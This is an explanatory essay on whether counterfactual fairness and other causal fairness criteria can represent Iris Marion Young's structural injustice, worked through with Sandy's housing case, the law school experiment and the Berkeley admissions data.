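# Can counterfactual fairness and other formal methods represent structural injustice?

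## Structural injustice and causal models: the background

Structural injustice is disadvantage that institutions, norms and many people's ordinary actions together produce for a social group, often without any single wrongdoer. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the idea its best-known form. In 2017, Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed counterfactual fairness as a test for machine-learning predictions about people. A prediction passes if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Applying the test requires a causal model, a set of equations describing what causes what. It is disputed whether such equations can represent structural injustice as Young described it. In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim defend Young's theory as a guide to governing AI but leave open whether knowledge of structural injustice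 can be quantitative or formal.

### Sandy's search for a flat

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, tells the story of Sandy, a white single mother of two. A developer has bought her run-down city apartment building and plans to turn it into condominiums. Sandy works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall and spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus, so she looks for somewhere closer. Most homes near the mall are single-family houses. The few flats there are too expensive, and most of the suburban flats she could afford are on the far side of the city, so she decides she has to buy a car. A housing subsidy would take about two years to come through. After two months of searching, she settles on a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from work, where the children would share the bedroom and she would sleep on a fold-out bed. Then she learns that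 the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She has already spent her savings on the down payment for the car, and she and her children now face homelessness.

Nobody in the story cheats her. An agent at an apartment-finding service goes out of his way to help her, and the deposit is what landlords there usually ask for. In the version retold in *State-Mediated Structural Injustice* (Blog of the APA, 2025), everyone she dealt with obeyed the law and treated her decently.

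Young argues by elimination that Sandy's situation is an injustice and not a misfortune. Sandy holds a steady job and follows the rules, so the fault is not hers. Her trouble is also not bad luck, like a lightning strike, because anyone could predict a shortage of decent cheap housing in a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit building. Young concludes that society caused it, through the normal conduct of renters, home buyers, lenders, brokers, developers, land-use regulators and transport planners. She grants that some people will contest this conclusion, but assumes it for the rest of the lecture.

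The assumption matters because many socially caused harms are not obviously unjust. Jonathan Wolff makes this point in his chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, eds., 2024). When millions of shoppers move online, many shops lose money, but few people would call this an injustice to a shopkeeper who still makes a decent profit. For Wolff, structural injustice therefore requires a social structure, a mechanism that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and an identifiable reason for thinking the harm unjust. A causal model might help with the first three, but the fourth is a moral premise that causal detail cannot supply.

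In the same collection, the legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou argues that Young lets the state off too lightly. Mantouvalou compares Sandy's case with the true story of Marcell, who works hard and tries to get a university education while welfare bureaucracy keeps him poor. Particular legal rules that appear legitimate caused much of his hardship. This narrows Young's claim that there is no wrongdoer to find, but hardly overturns it. Young says that a full account of poor people's housing troubles would include many specific wrongs, and her prediction of a shortage already depends on governments' failure to build.

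### What Young means by structure

Young (2005) gives the fullest definition in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, two years after the lecture. She writes that structural injustice exists when actions within institutions combine to put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and exercise their capacities, while the same processes let others dominate or give them abundant resources. She distinguishes this from one agent's wrongful act and from a state's deliberate repression. Every social structure both constrains and enables people, so the injustice depends on how a structure does this and how it affects people's opportunities, not on constraint alone.

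Young uses "structure" to mean rules and routines, the resources people can draw on from their social positions, and the lasting physical effects of earlier decisions. For example, a highway or rail line that planners laid down decades ago still shapes who can live near which job. All of this exists only as long as people keep acting it out, and it reinforces itself. Sandy wants to live in the suburbs partly because most people regard suburbs as more comfortable. Because people act on that belief, suburbs gain better schools and shops while some city neighbourhoods lose residents and money. This makes the belief truer and pushes suburban rents beyond Sandy's reach.

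Young uses the philosopher Marilyn Frye's image of a birdcage to explain why structural injustice is hard to see. No single wire could stop a bird from flying away, so someone who inspects the wires one at a time won't see that the bird is trapped by how they connect.

### Positional difference

Structural injustice falls on groups, so the theory needs an account of what a group is. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young defines a structural group as people who occupy similar positions in relations and institutions that condition their opportunities and life prospects. People with disabilities, for example, differ enormously in their bodies, but they form a group because tools, buildings and other people's expectations treat certain bodily functions as normal. Young rejects the more familiar account, which defines a group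 by attributes that its members share, such as a language, an ancestry or a sense of identity, because any list of essential attributes leaves out people whom everyone counts as members, and many members disagree with one another about nearly everything.

This is positional difference, which Young distinguishes from cultural difference in *Structural injustice and the politics of difference* (2008). Both are grounds for opposing policy that ignores group membership. A politics of cultural difference defends the value that a distinct nationality, ethnicity or religion has for individuals. A politics of positional difference is about the division of labour, which abilities a society trains in whom, and whose way of living counts as the standard. Young wants both, but she regrets that public debate has shifted towards culture, because the shift hides inequalities that respect for a group's customs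 would not reduce. Positional and cultural difference often overlap, as they do for most racial and ethnic groups.

Young holds that people's social position does not determine how their lives go. Some people in constrained positions do well through luck or unusually hard work, and some with few constraints waste their opportunities. She adds that two people with the same income are not equal in the relevant sense if one had to overcome far more obstacles to earn it. This matters for measurement because data on outcomes alone would miss the difference.

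### Why this is not discrimination

According to a definition that the Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Politics (2017) calls plausible, direct discrimination means treating one group worse than another at least partly because of what distinguishes them. Nothing like this happens to Sandy. Himmelreich and Lim imagine a landlord who demands a large deposit because of a stereotype about Black mothers and money. That would be direct discrimination, but in Young's case Sandy is white and the deposit is standard.

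Indirect discrimination comes closer, because it occurs when a rule applies to everybody alike but puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good enough reason. A three-month deposit may well be harder for single mothers to pay than for other renters, so a lawyer could try to bring Sandy's case as indirect discrimination. The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni has argued that structural injustice as a whole falls into this category. Sangiovanni imagines a man wired to a torture machine with fifty million switches, each of which also controls somebody's house lights. No single switch makes a difference he can feel, but together they cause him agony. People who know this and keep flipping their switches are treating him as an inferior, even if none of them means him harm.

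In a chapter of the 2024 collection, Jude Browne replies that the wiring makes the example too tidy, because everyone can see which people are connected to the victim and they can get together to rewire the lights. A family renting a house in London cannot similarly see how its rent affects any particular homeless person, and it has no reasonable alternative to living somewhere. Browne defines structural injustice as untraceable, so once someone traces a harm to the people behind it, the harm becomes an ordinary matter of fault.

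Taken strictly, that would spell trouble for any attempt at a formal model, since a causal model is a device for tracing. But Young's own claim is more limited. What cannot be traced, she says, is which actions of which agents caused which part of the outcome: nobody can show that one professional's purchase of a renovated condominium made Sandy's landlord sell. She is quite confident about causes of a general kind, and names housing markets, planning and finance among them. A model that links deposit rules to homelessness across a city, without accusing any one landlord, is compatible with everything she says. (Young builds a separate theory of responsibility on this point, in which people who take part in a process share a duty to change it.)

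Discrimination can still contribute to structural injustice. In Young's account of segregated American neighbourhoods, racist treatment confines many people of colour to certain districts. Owners then let buildings decay, investors stay away, politicians attend to richer streets, and employers move to distant suburbs for their own reasons. If all discrimination stopped tomorrow, these other processes would continue for some time.

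### Causal models, with Sandy as the example

Causal modelling goes back to the American biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model predicts how a system behaves, including what would happen under interventions and what would have happened if things had been different. A small model of Sandy's predicament, with invented figures, illustrates these predictions.

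A variable is anything that can take different values. Let U be a renter's savings at the start, in dollars. Let C be 1 if the renter buys a car and 0 if not, let S be the savings left afterwards, and let H be 1 if the renter gets the flat and 0 if not. A car takes a down payment of 3,000, and rent is 800 a month, so that three months' deposit comes to 2,400. Assume that without a usable bus everyone who can afford a car buys one. Then:

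- C = 1 if U ≥ 3,000, and otherwise 0
- S = U − 3,000 × C
- H = 1 if S ≥ 2,400, and otherwise 0

Each equation describes how the variable on its left depends on its causes. A diagram of the model has an arrow from each cause to its effect: from U to C, from U and C to S, and from S to H. U is a background variable, which means that nothing else in the model causes it, and an outsider usually cannot observe it. Once U has a value, the equations determine the other variables. For example, if Sandy starts with 3,000, she buys the car, has nothing left and does not get the flat.

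An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations as they are. To set C to 0, for example, the modeller replaces the equation for C with C = 0 and recalculates S and H. Modularity is the assumption that the other equations still hold after this change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitable causal process from outside the system, with no essential connection to human action, so it need not be anything a person could do.

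A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened to a particular person, of the form "if the one event had not occurred, the other would not have occurred either". Working it out takes three steps. First, the modeller infers the background from what did happen. Sandy bought a car and has nothing left, so U must have been 3,000. Second, the modeller intervenes by setting C = 0. Third, the modeller recomputes the rest with U held at 3,000, which gives S = 3,000 and H = 1. Sandy would therefore have had the flat if she had not bought the car. She might then have had no way of getting to work, but this model leaves out her job.

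Correlation differs from causation, as an example with 210 renters shows. A hundred start with 10,000 dollars, ten start with 3,000 like Sandy, and a hundred start with 1,000. The first two groups buy cars. Of the 110 car owners, 100 then rent a flat, while none of the 100 people without cars do. Car ownership and housing are almost perfectly correlated, yet in this model buying a car never helped anyone rent a flat, and it prevented ten people from renting one. If nobody had bought a car, 110 people would have flats instead of 100. The correlation arises because savings affect whether people can get a car and whether they can get a flat.

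### Two meanings of "structural"

In structural causal modelling, modellers call equations like these structural because they describe how a variable's value is produced, rather than just summarising a statistical pattern. Even a model of a kettle can be structural in this sense. Young's structures are social and consist of rules, positions, roads, and habits that thousands of people keep up. A paper presented as a "structural" analysis of inequality may therefore use structural equations but represent very little social structure.

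In Sandy's model, the landlords' custom of asking for three months' rent is social structure in Young's sense, and it appears in the third equation as the number 2,400. While it remains a constant, no intervention on the variables can change it, and the reader's attention is drawn to Sandy's car. The modeller can fix this by adding a variable M for the number of months and writing the condition as S ≥ 800 × M. With M set to 0, all 210 renters get flats.

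We should be suspicious of that last result, because a model in which each renter's outcome depends only on that renter's own savings leaves out the shortage of decent cheap flats in Young's city. It also leaves out feedback loops like the one between suburban preferences and suburban schools. Standard causal models do not allow arrows to form a circle, but a modeller can represent such a loop by dating the variables, so that this year's preferences affect next year's schools.

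### Three questions about formal fairness

Computer scientists had simpler tests of fairness before they began using causal models. Demographic parity requires a decision procedure to give the favourable result to the same proportion of each group. Equality of opportunity requires this only among the people who in fact qualify for the favourable result, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. Anyone with the right records can check both without a causal model. A letting agency could pass both tests for men and women while turning Sandy away, if it turned away men at the same rates as women. Counterfactual fairness also takes into account what caused the results, which is why it looks like the better candidate for representing structural injustice.

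Whether it succeeds depends first on whether such a model can represent structural disadvantage. Deposit rules were easy to include. Shortages, feedback and the positions that make someone a member of a group are harder. A richer model may be able to include them, or some of them may not be expressible in a causal model.

Even if they do fit, it is hard to know whether the model is right. An analyst who saw only the cars and flats of the 210 renters might draw a causal arrow from cars to flats and advise Sandy to buy a second car. Real societies have many background variables, most of them unrecorded. Himmelreich and Lim illustrate the difficulty with two job applicants, Emily and Lakisha. Being fair means treating like cases alike, but in an unjust society it is hard to tell which differences between the two women injustice has produced and which would exist anyway.

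Satisfying the criterion may not amount to justice. Himmelreich and Lim describe an American algorithm that selected patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. It predicted costs without significant racial bias. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Conversely, they argue that preferential hiring may be unfair in the formal sense of treating like cases differently, but that justice may still call for it.

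## How counterfactual fairness works and where social disadvantage enters it

A lender that checks its decisions for equality of opportunity has to trust its records of who repaid. If customers avoid women-owned businesses, more of those businesses fail, and women look like worse borrowers in the records. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) wanted a criterion that an institution could apply even when its recorded outcomes are unfair. They therefore distinguished the recorded outcome from the prediction and required only the prediction to be fair.

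### The definition

The notation has five letters. A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex. X is everything else the institution has recorded about a person, and U is the person's background variables, which nobody has recorded. Y is the outcome that the institution wants to predict, such as a grade or a loan default, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the prediction. In the slightly simpler notation that the same four authors use in a later review, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

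P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every record x, every possible prediction y, and all values a and a′ of the attribute.

A person's membership in group a and record x are evidence about that person's background. Given this evidence, the definition requires each possible prediction to have the same probability whether the model leaves the person in group a or moves the person to group a′. The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides because the evidence always comes from the actual person. The definition uses probabilities because a record rarely determines someone's background exactly.

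Counterfactual fairness is a requirement about individuals, so it can detect unfairness that a comparison of group averages misses. Loftus and colleagues imagine a population with two equally common backgrounds. People with one background get a prediction of 1 if they belong to group 1 and 0 if they belong to group 0, and the predictions are reversed for people with the other background. Half of each group gets a prediction of 1, so the group averages are equal, but changing any person's group would flip that person's prediction.

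Someone has to decide which attributes deserve protection before counterfactual fairness can be applied, and no formula helps with that decision. The definition also sets no standard of accuracy. Ricardo Silva, one of the definition's four original authors, points out in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) that an institution could satisfy the criterion by flipping a coin.

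### One applicant with two scores

Suppose that scores on an admissions test follow the equation

X = 60 + 10A + U

where A is 0 for members of a disadvantaged group and 1 for everyone else, and U averages zero in both groups. An applicant with A = 0 scores 65. The three steps for computing a counterfactual, which Sandy's car illustrated earlier, have names in this literature:

- **Abduction** finds the background: since 65 = 60 + 0 + U, the applicant's U is 5.
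- **Action** changes A from 0 to 1.
- **Prediction** gives the counterfactual score, 60 + 10 + 5 = 75.

A university that ranks applicants by X alone would rank this person higher in the counterfactual world, so its ranking fails the test even though the university never looks at applicants' groups. Ranking by U passes, because this person's U is 5 in both worlds. But the university needs to know each applicant's group to calculate U, because U = X − 60 − 10A. Someone from the advantaged group who also scored 65 has a U of −5, which is ten points lower.

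This is why Kusner and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting the protected attribute and using the rest of the data. In their example, a car insurer sets prices by car colour alone. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them. If the insurer adds race to a simple linear model, the model can subtract the part of the colour preference associated with race, leaving a measure of aggression.

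In the test-score equation, social disadvantage enters through the number 10. Those ten points might come from badly funded schools, paid work during term, a long bus journey, the price of tutoring, or all of these acting on one another. They might also come from one bigoted examiner who deducts ten points from every script by a member of the group. Young would call the first situation structural injustice and the second a wrong done by an individual, but the equation, the applicant's counterfactual score and the fair prediction are the same in both. This may not matter for correcting a ranking, but it matters a great deal for representing structural injustice, because Young's definition concerns how a disadvantage comes about.

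The equation also gives everyone in the group the same disadvantage and assigns everything else to U. If a neighbourhood lowers the scores of all its residents, and the modeller has not connected neighbourhood to A, its effect becomes part of U and counts as a fair basis for ranking. Changing an applicant from A = 0 to A = 1 also assumes that race or sex can be a cause, which Kusner and colleagues defend and others dispute.

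### From the definition to an algorithm

Kusner and colleagues turn the definition into a method with a lemma, which states that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. A descendant of A is any variable that A affects, directly or through other variables. The proof follows from the three steps. Changing A alters only its descendants, so a variable that is not a descendant keeps the same distribution in both worlds, and so does anything calculated only from such variables. A predictor can always use background variables, because by definition nothing else in the model causes them.

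The learning algorithm takes a set of past cases and a causal model, which the analyst must supply. For each past case, it draws many values of U that are compatible with that person's group and record. It then trains a predictor of Y using only these values and any recorded variables that A does not affect. For a new applicant, it draws values of U again and averages the resulting predictions. The predictor is still trained to match Y, even if Y is biased, but it can reproduce only as much of Y as its permitted inputs can explain.

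How the analyst finds U depends on how much the analyst is willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues describe three levels:

- At **Level 1**, the predictor uses only recorded variables that the protected attribute does not affect. This needs few assumptions, but where the attribute is race or sex there may be no such variables.
- At **Level 2**, the analyst posits a hidden variable with a real-world meaning, such as talent, which influences the records along with some randomness. The records then give evidence about it.
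- At **Level 3**, the equations fix each record completely, for example as a group average plus a personal error term. The error term becomes the input. The test-score equation above is a Level 3 model.

Higher levels let the predictor use more of the information in X, at the price of equations that no data can fully test.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, to predict each student's average grade in the first year. The data also include race, sex, college grades and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Since Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affect all the grades and scores, they had no variables they could use at Level 1.

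For Level 2, they posited a hidden variable called knowledge, K, which together with race and sex influences college grades, LSAT score and first-year grade. K follows the same bell curve for every race and both sexes, so it can hardly be knowledge in the ordinary sense, because students from worse schools often do know less. It is closer to what remains of a student's record after every average difference between groups has been attributed to race and sex. For Level 3, they predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex alone, and used the differences between each student's actual and predicted results.

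| Predictor | Inputs | Error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | College grades and LSAT score | 0.894 |
| Fair, Level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, Level 3 | Personal error terms | 0.918 |

RMSE, the root mean squared error, measures the typical gap between predicted and actual grades. It is about 6 and 5 per cent higher for the two fair predictors than for the full model. This loss of accuracy is modest, and part of it may reflect only that the fair predictors reproduce less bias, because accuracy is measured against first-year grades, which "Counterfactual Fairness" treats as biased.

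The experiment also tested whether the two ordinary predictors were counterfactually fair. For this test, the paper assumed that its own Level 2 model was the true model of the world. The model was fitted to the data and used to generate simulated students. The students' race or sex was then changed in the model, and the predictions before and after were compared. Changing race clearly shifted the full model's predictions and shifted the unaware model's somewhat less. Changing sex made little difference, because the fitted Level 2 model contained only a weak link from sex to grades and LSAT scores.

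The fair predictors would pass such a test by construction. Kusner and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that researchers normally assess causal methods on simulations that obey the methods' assumptions. That reasonably justifies using the experiment to check an algorithm, but the experiment does not test whether race affects American law students in the way the model describes. The model also includes no school policy, fee or admissions practice through which race might affect them.

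### The claim to remove historical bias

Kusner and colleagues say that their procedure fits the recorded outcome as closely as fairness allows, "removing historical biases as a by-product". In their loan example, the outcome is whether a borrower defaults, and the record is assumed to be perfectly accurate. People without jobs default more often, and a qualified person gets a job unless the employer is prejudiced against their group. Group membership is then a cause of default, through employment, and a lender who simply predicts default would carry the employer's prejudice into the loan decision. Counterfactual fairness rules this out, but equality of opportunity does not, because it uses actual defaults as its standard.

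The example shows that the criterion can take account of an injustice outside the lender's own conduct, which the simpler tests cannot do. But the example has a flaw that the authors do not discuss. Their model has two background variables, the applicant's qualifications and the employer's prejudice, and the lemma permits a predictor to use both. A lender could therefore mark down everyone who faces a prejudiced employer. The predictor would pass, because a member of the favoured group who faced the same employer would be marked down too. The employer's prejudice would still lower the scores of the people it harms, and it would also lower the scores of some people it does not harm.

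Something similar happens in their policing example. A city wants to estimate crime by neighbourhood to decide where to send police. Its data include each resident's race, neighbourhood and arrest record. Segregated housing has tied neighbourhood to race, and more policing leads to more arrests, so a resident without an arrest record may have committed a crime without being caught. Kusner and colleagues recommend basing predictions on U rather than on neighbourhood, but they describe U as the totality of socioeconomic factors and policing practices that influence where people live and whether they get arrested. The variable that the method treats as fair to use therefore includes much of what Young means by structure.

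Even when the model is well chosen, the method changes the prediction Ŷ but not the outcome Y. In an appendix, the authors consider a bank that lends fairly to women who own businesses, while customers continue to avoid those businesses. They say that fair predictions cannot directly change society's biases, but they hope that more successful businesses owned by women would gradually weaken the prejudice. Loftus and colleagues add that they make no formal claim about how fair predictions would lead to a world in which group membership no longer affects outcomes.

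Silva considers the case where prejudiced customers make a business more likely to fail, so that a counterfactually fair loan may leave its owner in debt. He argues that institutions should share the burden of failure, for instance through public funds, tax incentives for banks, or easy transfers for students who struggle on a demanding course. Young would recognise these as structural changes, but none of them follows from the fairness criterion, and the causal model used for the loan decision has no variable for any of them.

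### Whether the criterion amounts to demographic parity

In the test-score example, a university could get the same ranking without a causal model. The average score is 60 in one group and 70 in the other, and subtracting their group's average from each applicant's score gives U. If U has the same distribution in both groups, so do the adjusted scores, and subtraction alone achieves demographic parity. Causal modeling may therefore add nothing.

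In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) try to prove the claim in the title. They first argue that a counterfactually fair predictor always satisfies demographic parity. Changing the protected attribute doesn't change the prediction, so the prediction depends only on the background variables. Those variables are independent of the attribute, so the predictions must have the same distribution in both groups. They then argue that a trivial modification makes any predictor that satisfies parity counterfactually fair. They declare the original predictor's output to be the estimate of the background variable, and have a new predictor return that estimate. Changing someone's group leaves the estimate fixed, so the new prediction doesn't change either.

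They also reran the law school study. The Level 2 predictor satisfied parity, but the Level 3 predictor clearly did not. A much simpler method had a lower error than Level 2 (0.921 against 0.936). It finds each student's percentile within their own group and assigns the grade at that percentile of the whole population. This method also preserves the order of students within a group, whereas the predictors modelled on the 2017 paper ranked the same forty Black men in very different orders. Silva replies that one should expect such differences when predictors use different information and the grades are hard to predict.

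Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies parity in the most basic kind of model, but he denies that parity implies counterfactual fairness. His counterexample, adapted to the test scores, shows why. Each applicant has two potential scores, 60 + U₀ as a member of the disadvantaged group and 70 + U₁ as a member of the other. U₀ and U₁ each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and they have correlation ρ. The applicant who scored 65 has U₀ = 5.

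If ρ is 1, then U₁ is also 5 and the counterfactual score is 75, as before. If ρ is 0.5, the counterfactual score is uncertain, centred on 72.5 with a standard deviation of nearly 9. If ρ is 0, the best guess is 70, the average for the advantaged group. The university's ranking by adjusted score satisfies parity in all three cases, but it satisfies counterfactual fairness only when ρ is 1, because otherwise the applicant's adjusted score would generally have been something other than 5. Nobody takes the test as a member of both groups, so the score distributions look the same whatever ρ is, and no experiment could tell the cases apart.

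Silva is right on this point, and the two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is fixed. Their proof works because they choose the model after seeing the predictor. Silva objects that calling a number in a proof a background variable does not make it a cause. A model built this way does not explain how the scores came about, so it cannot represent the origin of a disparity. The theorem is still a useful warning, because an institution that reports a counterfactually fair predictor may have chosen its model in much the same way. Even honest modellers can differ. Álvarez (2026) notes in *Implementing Causal Perception* that two parties with different causal models may find that the same criterion holds to different degrees.

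Silva's defence also has a drawback. In his example, counterfactual fairness adds only the parameter ρ to parity, and ρ describes how a person's score in this world relates to the same person's score in another. It doesn't represent schools, rents or examiners. The gap between the groups is ten points whatever the value of ρ, and no value explains what caused it. Counterfactual fairness therefore does have causal content that parity lacks, but not the kind that Young's theory needs.

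The implication from counterfactual fairness to parity, which Silva grants, also has exceptions, and these are the important ones for structural injustice. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) observe in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness* that a child's race in the United States is associated with the family's education, its economic position and the neighbourhood of birth. A child's race does not cause the parents' level of education, so a modeller may class parental education as a non-descendant of race and let the predictor use it. The predictor would then be counterfactually fair but would still favour white applicants, so counterfactual fairness is a weaker requirement than parity here. Kusner and colleagues suggest that modellers should normally also protect the causes of a protected attribute, such as a mother's race. Silva has since stressed that this was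 never a requirement and depends on a value judgement.

Where the exceptions do not arise, parity gives an easy check for counterfactual fairness. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, in models of its admissions example without hidden common causes, a counterfactually fair process must satisfy parity, so a failed parity test is evidence against counterfactual fairness. The same reasoning helps explain why the Level 3 predictor failed in Rosenblatt and Witter's rerun. Its personal error terms were supposed to be independent of race and sex but were not. Silva calls such a model misspecified, which is a good reason not to blame the definition of counterfactual fairness, but the model's assumptions closely resemble those of the published experiment.

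The newest result, in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026), relates counterfactual fairness to parity more exactly. The paper considers a fixed causal model with one hidden variable, such as a student's ability, and treats all other influences as chance events that are redrawn in the counterfactual world. Under these conditions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to parity at each level of ability, meaning that predictions for equally able men and women must have the same distribution. This is stricter than overall parity. On the law school data, with race as the attribute, a method that aimed only at overall parity left 8.8 per cent of the original unfairness by the stricter measure. The paper's own method left 0.9 per cent, with almost the same accuracy.

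Those figures used an estimate of ability from a Level 2 model. When the researchers used a neural network instead, their method left 20 per cent of the unfairness, and the overall-parity method made it more than sixteen times worse than before. They caution that bias may persist if the estimate of "intrinsic ability" is still entangled with the protected attribute. In a society where schooling depends on race, an estimate drawn from grades and test scores seems likely to have this problem.

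### People who never reach the data

Fawkes and colleagues raise a problem closer to Young's concerns. Most models in this literature assume that background variables are independent of the protected attribute and that nothing else causes both the attribute and the records. Together, these assumptions amount to treating group membership as randomly assigned, like a drug in a clinical trial. For the law school data, this implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would have looked just like the women who did apply. In the 1950s, most of those men would probably not have gone to college if they had been born female.

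Extending the test-score example, again with invented numbers, illustrates the problem. Suppose that U is spread evenly between −20 and 20 in both groups, and that only people who score at least 65 apply. Members of the advantaged group then apply if their U is at least −5, but members of the disadvantaged group apply only if theirs is at least 5. The data therefore leave out everyone in the disadvantaged group with a U between −5 and 5, who would have applied if they had belonged to the advantaged group.

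Among those who apply, the averages are 72.5 and 77.5, so an analyst who fits the equation to applicants will find a disadvantage of 5 points instead of 10. The applicant with a score of 65, whose true U is 5, now appears to be 7.5 points below the group's average and has a counterfactual score of 70. The model detects less of an exclusion the earlier and more thorough it is, which is a serious defect when an injustice works by discouraging people long before any decision.

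Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor that is fair according to a model of this type satisfies demographic parity among the people in the data. They argue that when selection has distorted the data, the predictor's fairness has no causal meaning beyond this parity. They illustrate the unfairness with a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who applies despite the disability is probably exceptional, but the model would match that person with an average applicant who has no disability.

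Silva answers that a suitable model can include the assumption that the disability never raises anyone's score. If two applicants have equal scores and one has the disability, then without it that applicant would have scored at least as high as the other did, so a sensible predictor ranks that applicant at least as high. The assumption does not determine how far ahead the disabled applicant should be, which depends on people who never applied. Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important and regards it as a difficulty for causal modelling in general. A modeller could add a variable for who applies, but would then need data on people who did not apply.

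### Different histories call for different tests

Because selection matters, no single group statistic is likely to match counterfactual fairness in every circumstance. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, work out which statistic matches it in which circumstances. Besides demographic parity, they use equalised odds and calibration. Equalised odds requires that, among people with the same actual outcome, the groups receive each prediction at the same rate. Calibration requires that, among people with the same prediction, the outcome is equally common in each group.

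| How the disparity got into the data | Example | Matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police bias makes it likelier that one group's crimes enter the records | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the outcome | Both illness and social position affect who has lab work done | Equalised odds |
| Selection on the predictors | A bank has data only on its own customers, whose finances and group affected their choice of bank | Calibration |

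They checked this on census income data, adding an artificial protected group and then each kind of distortion in turn. Each time, a counterfactually fair predictor came within 0.004 of satisfying the test matching that distortion and missed the other tests by about 0.08 to 0.82.

This result supports the causal approach more than Silva's reply does, because here the history of a disparity changes what fairness requires. Two datasets could show the same gap between groups but need different corrections, one because the police recorded crimes unequally and the other because some people never entered the sample. An analyst couldn't choose the right correction from a statistic alone and would also need to know how the gap arose. The analyst could then use the theorem to turn that knowledge into something measurable.

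Anthis and Veitch also make the claim about removing bias more exact. When the link between group and outcome comes only from selection on the predictors, the most accurate fair predictor for the distorted data is also the most accurate of all predictors for an undistorted population. The same holds for selection on the outcome if the outcome is equally common in both populations. They found no comparably simple condition for measurement error, the case that most resembles policing, where arrests stand in for crimes.

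All of this depends on an assumption that excludes much of structural injustice. Anthis and Veitch require the association between group and outcome to be "purely spurious", meaning that changing someone's group would not change the actual outcome. In their recidivism example, race affects who gets reported and prosecuted but not who commits crimes. Sandy's case is different because disadvantage can change the outcome itself, as prejudice did in Kusner and colleagues' loan example. A landlord might want to predict which tenants will miss a payment. If long commutes, car loans and childcare costs cause single mothers to miss more payments than other tenants do, the landlord's records contain no error and the matching theorem no longer applies.

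## Choosing which unjust influences to remove

Counterfactual fairness rules out every influence of a protected attribute on a prediction, direct or indirect, which is often more than people want. A building firm may reasonably test whether applicants can lift heavy loads, even though more men than women will pass. Several groups of computer scientists have therefore developed methods that remove some influences and keep others. Users of these methods must decide which influences are unfair, and an old dispute about university admissions shows how much this choice matters.

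### The Berkeley admissions case

In 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate programmes at the University of California, Berkeley. The university accepted 44 per cent of the men but only 35 per cent of the women, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. Three researchers, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, then examined each department separately and found hardly any bias against women. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives figures for the six largest departments:

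| Department | Women's admission rate | Men's admission rate | Women applying | Men applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 62% | 108 | 825 |
| B | 68% | 63% | 25 | 560 |
| C | 34% | 37% | 593 | 325 |
| D | 35% | 33% | 375 | 417 |
| E | 24% | 28% | 393 | 191 |
| F | 7% | 6% | 341 | 373 |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments. Yet the departments together admitted 45 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. About half of the men applied to departments A and B, which accepted most applicants, but only 7 per cent of the women did.

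A causal graph of the case has two routes from sex to admission. One is a direct arrow, which represents any difference an applicant's sex makes to the admissions committee's decision, and the other passes through the applicant's choice of department. The direct effect of sex is the change in women's admission rate if committees treated them as they treat men but the women still applied to the same departments. The indirect effect is the further change if the women also applied where men do. Path-specific effects extend this idea to larger graphs, where the analyst picks any set of routes and calculates how much influence travels along them.

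In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) give the standard formula for a direct effect. For Berkeley, with m standing for a department, it becomes

Σₘ [P(admitted | man, m) − P(admitted | woman, m)] × P(m | woman)

The analyst calculates how many of the women's actual applications would have succeeded if each department had admitted women at its rate for men. For the six departments, that is about 556 out of 1,835, and the departments actually admitted about 557. So the direct effect is practically zero, and the whole gap is indirect.

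The answer changes if the analyst starts from the men. If each department had admitted men at its rate for women, 51 per cent of the men would have got in instead of 45 per cent, mostly because department A admitted women at a much higher rate. In the University of Pennsylvania notes, weighting each department by its total number of applicants gives admission rates of 39 per cent for men and 43 per cent for women. All of these calculations assume that no unrecorded factor influences both where people apply and whether they get in. If the 108 women who applied to department A were unusually well qualified, comparing them with its 825 men is misleading.

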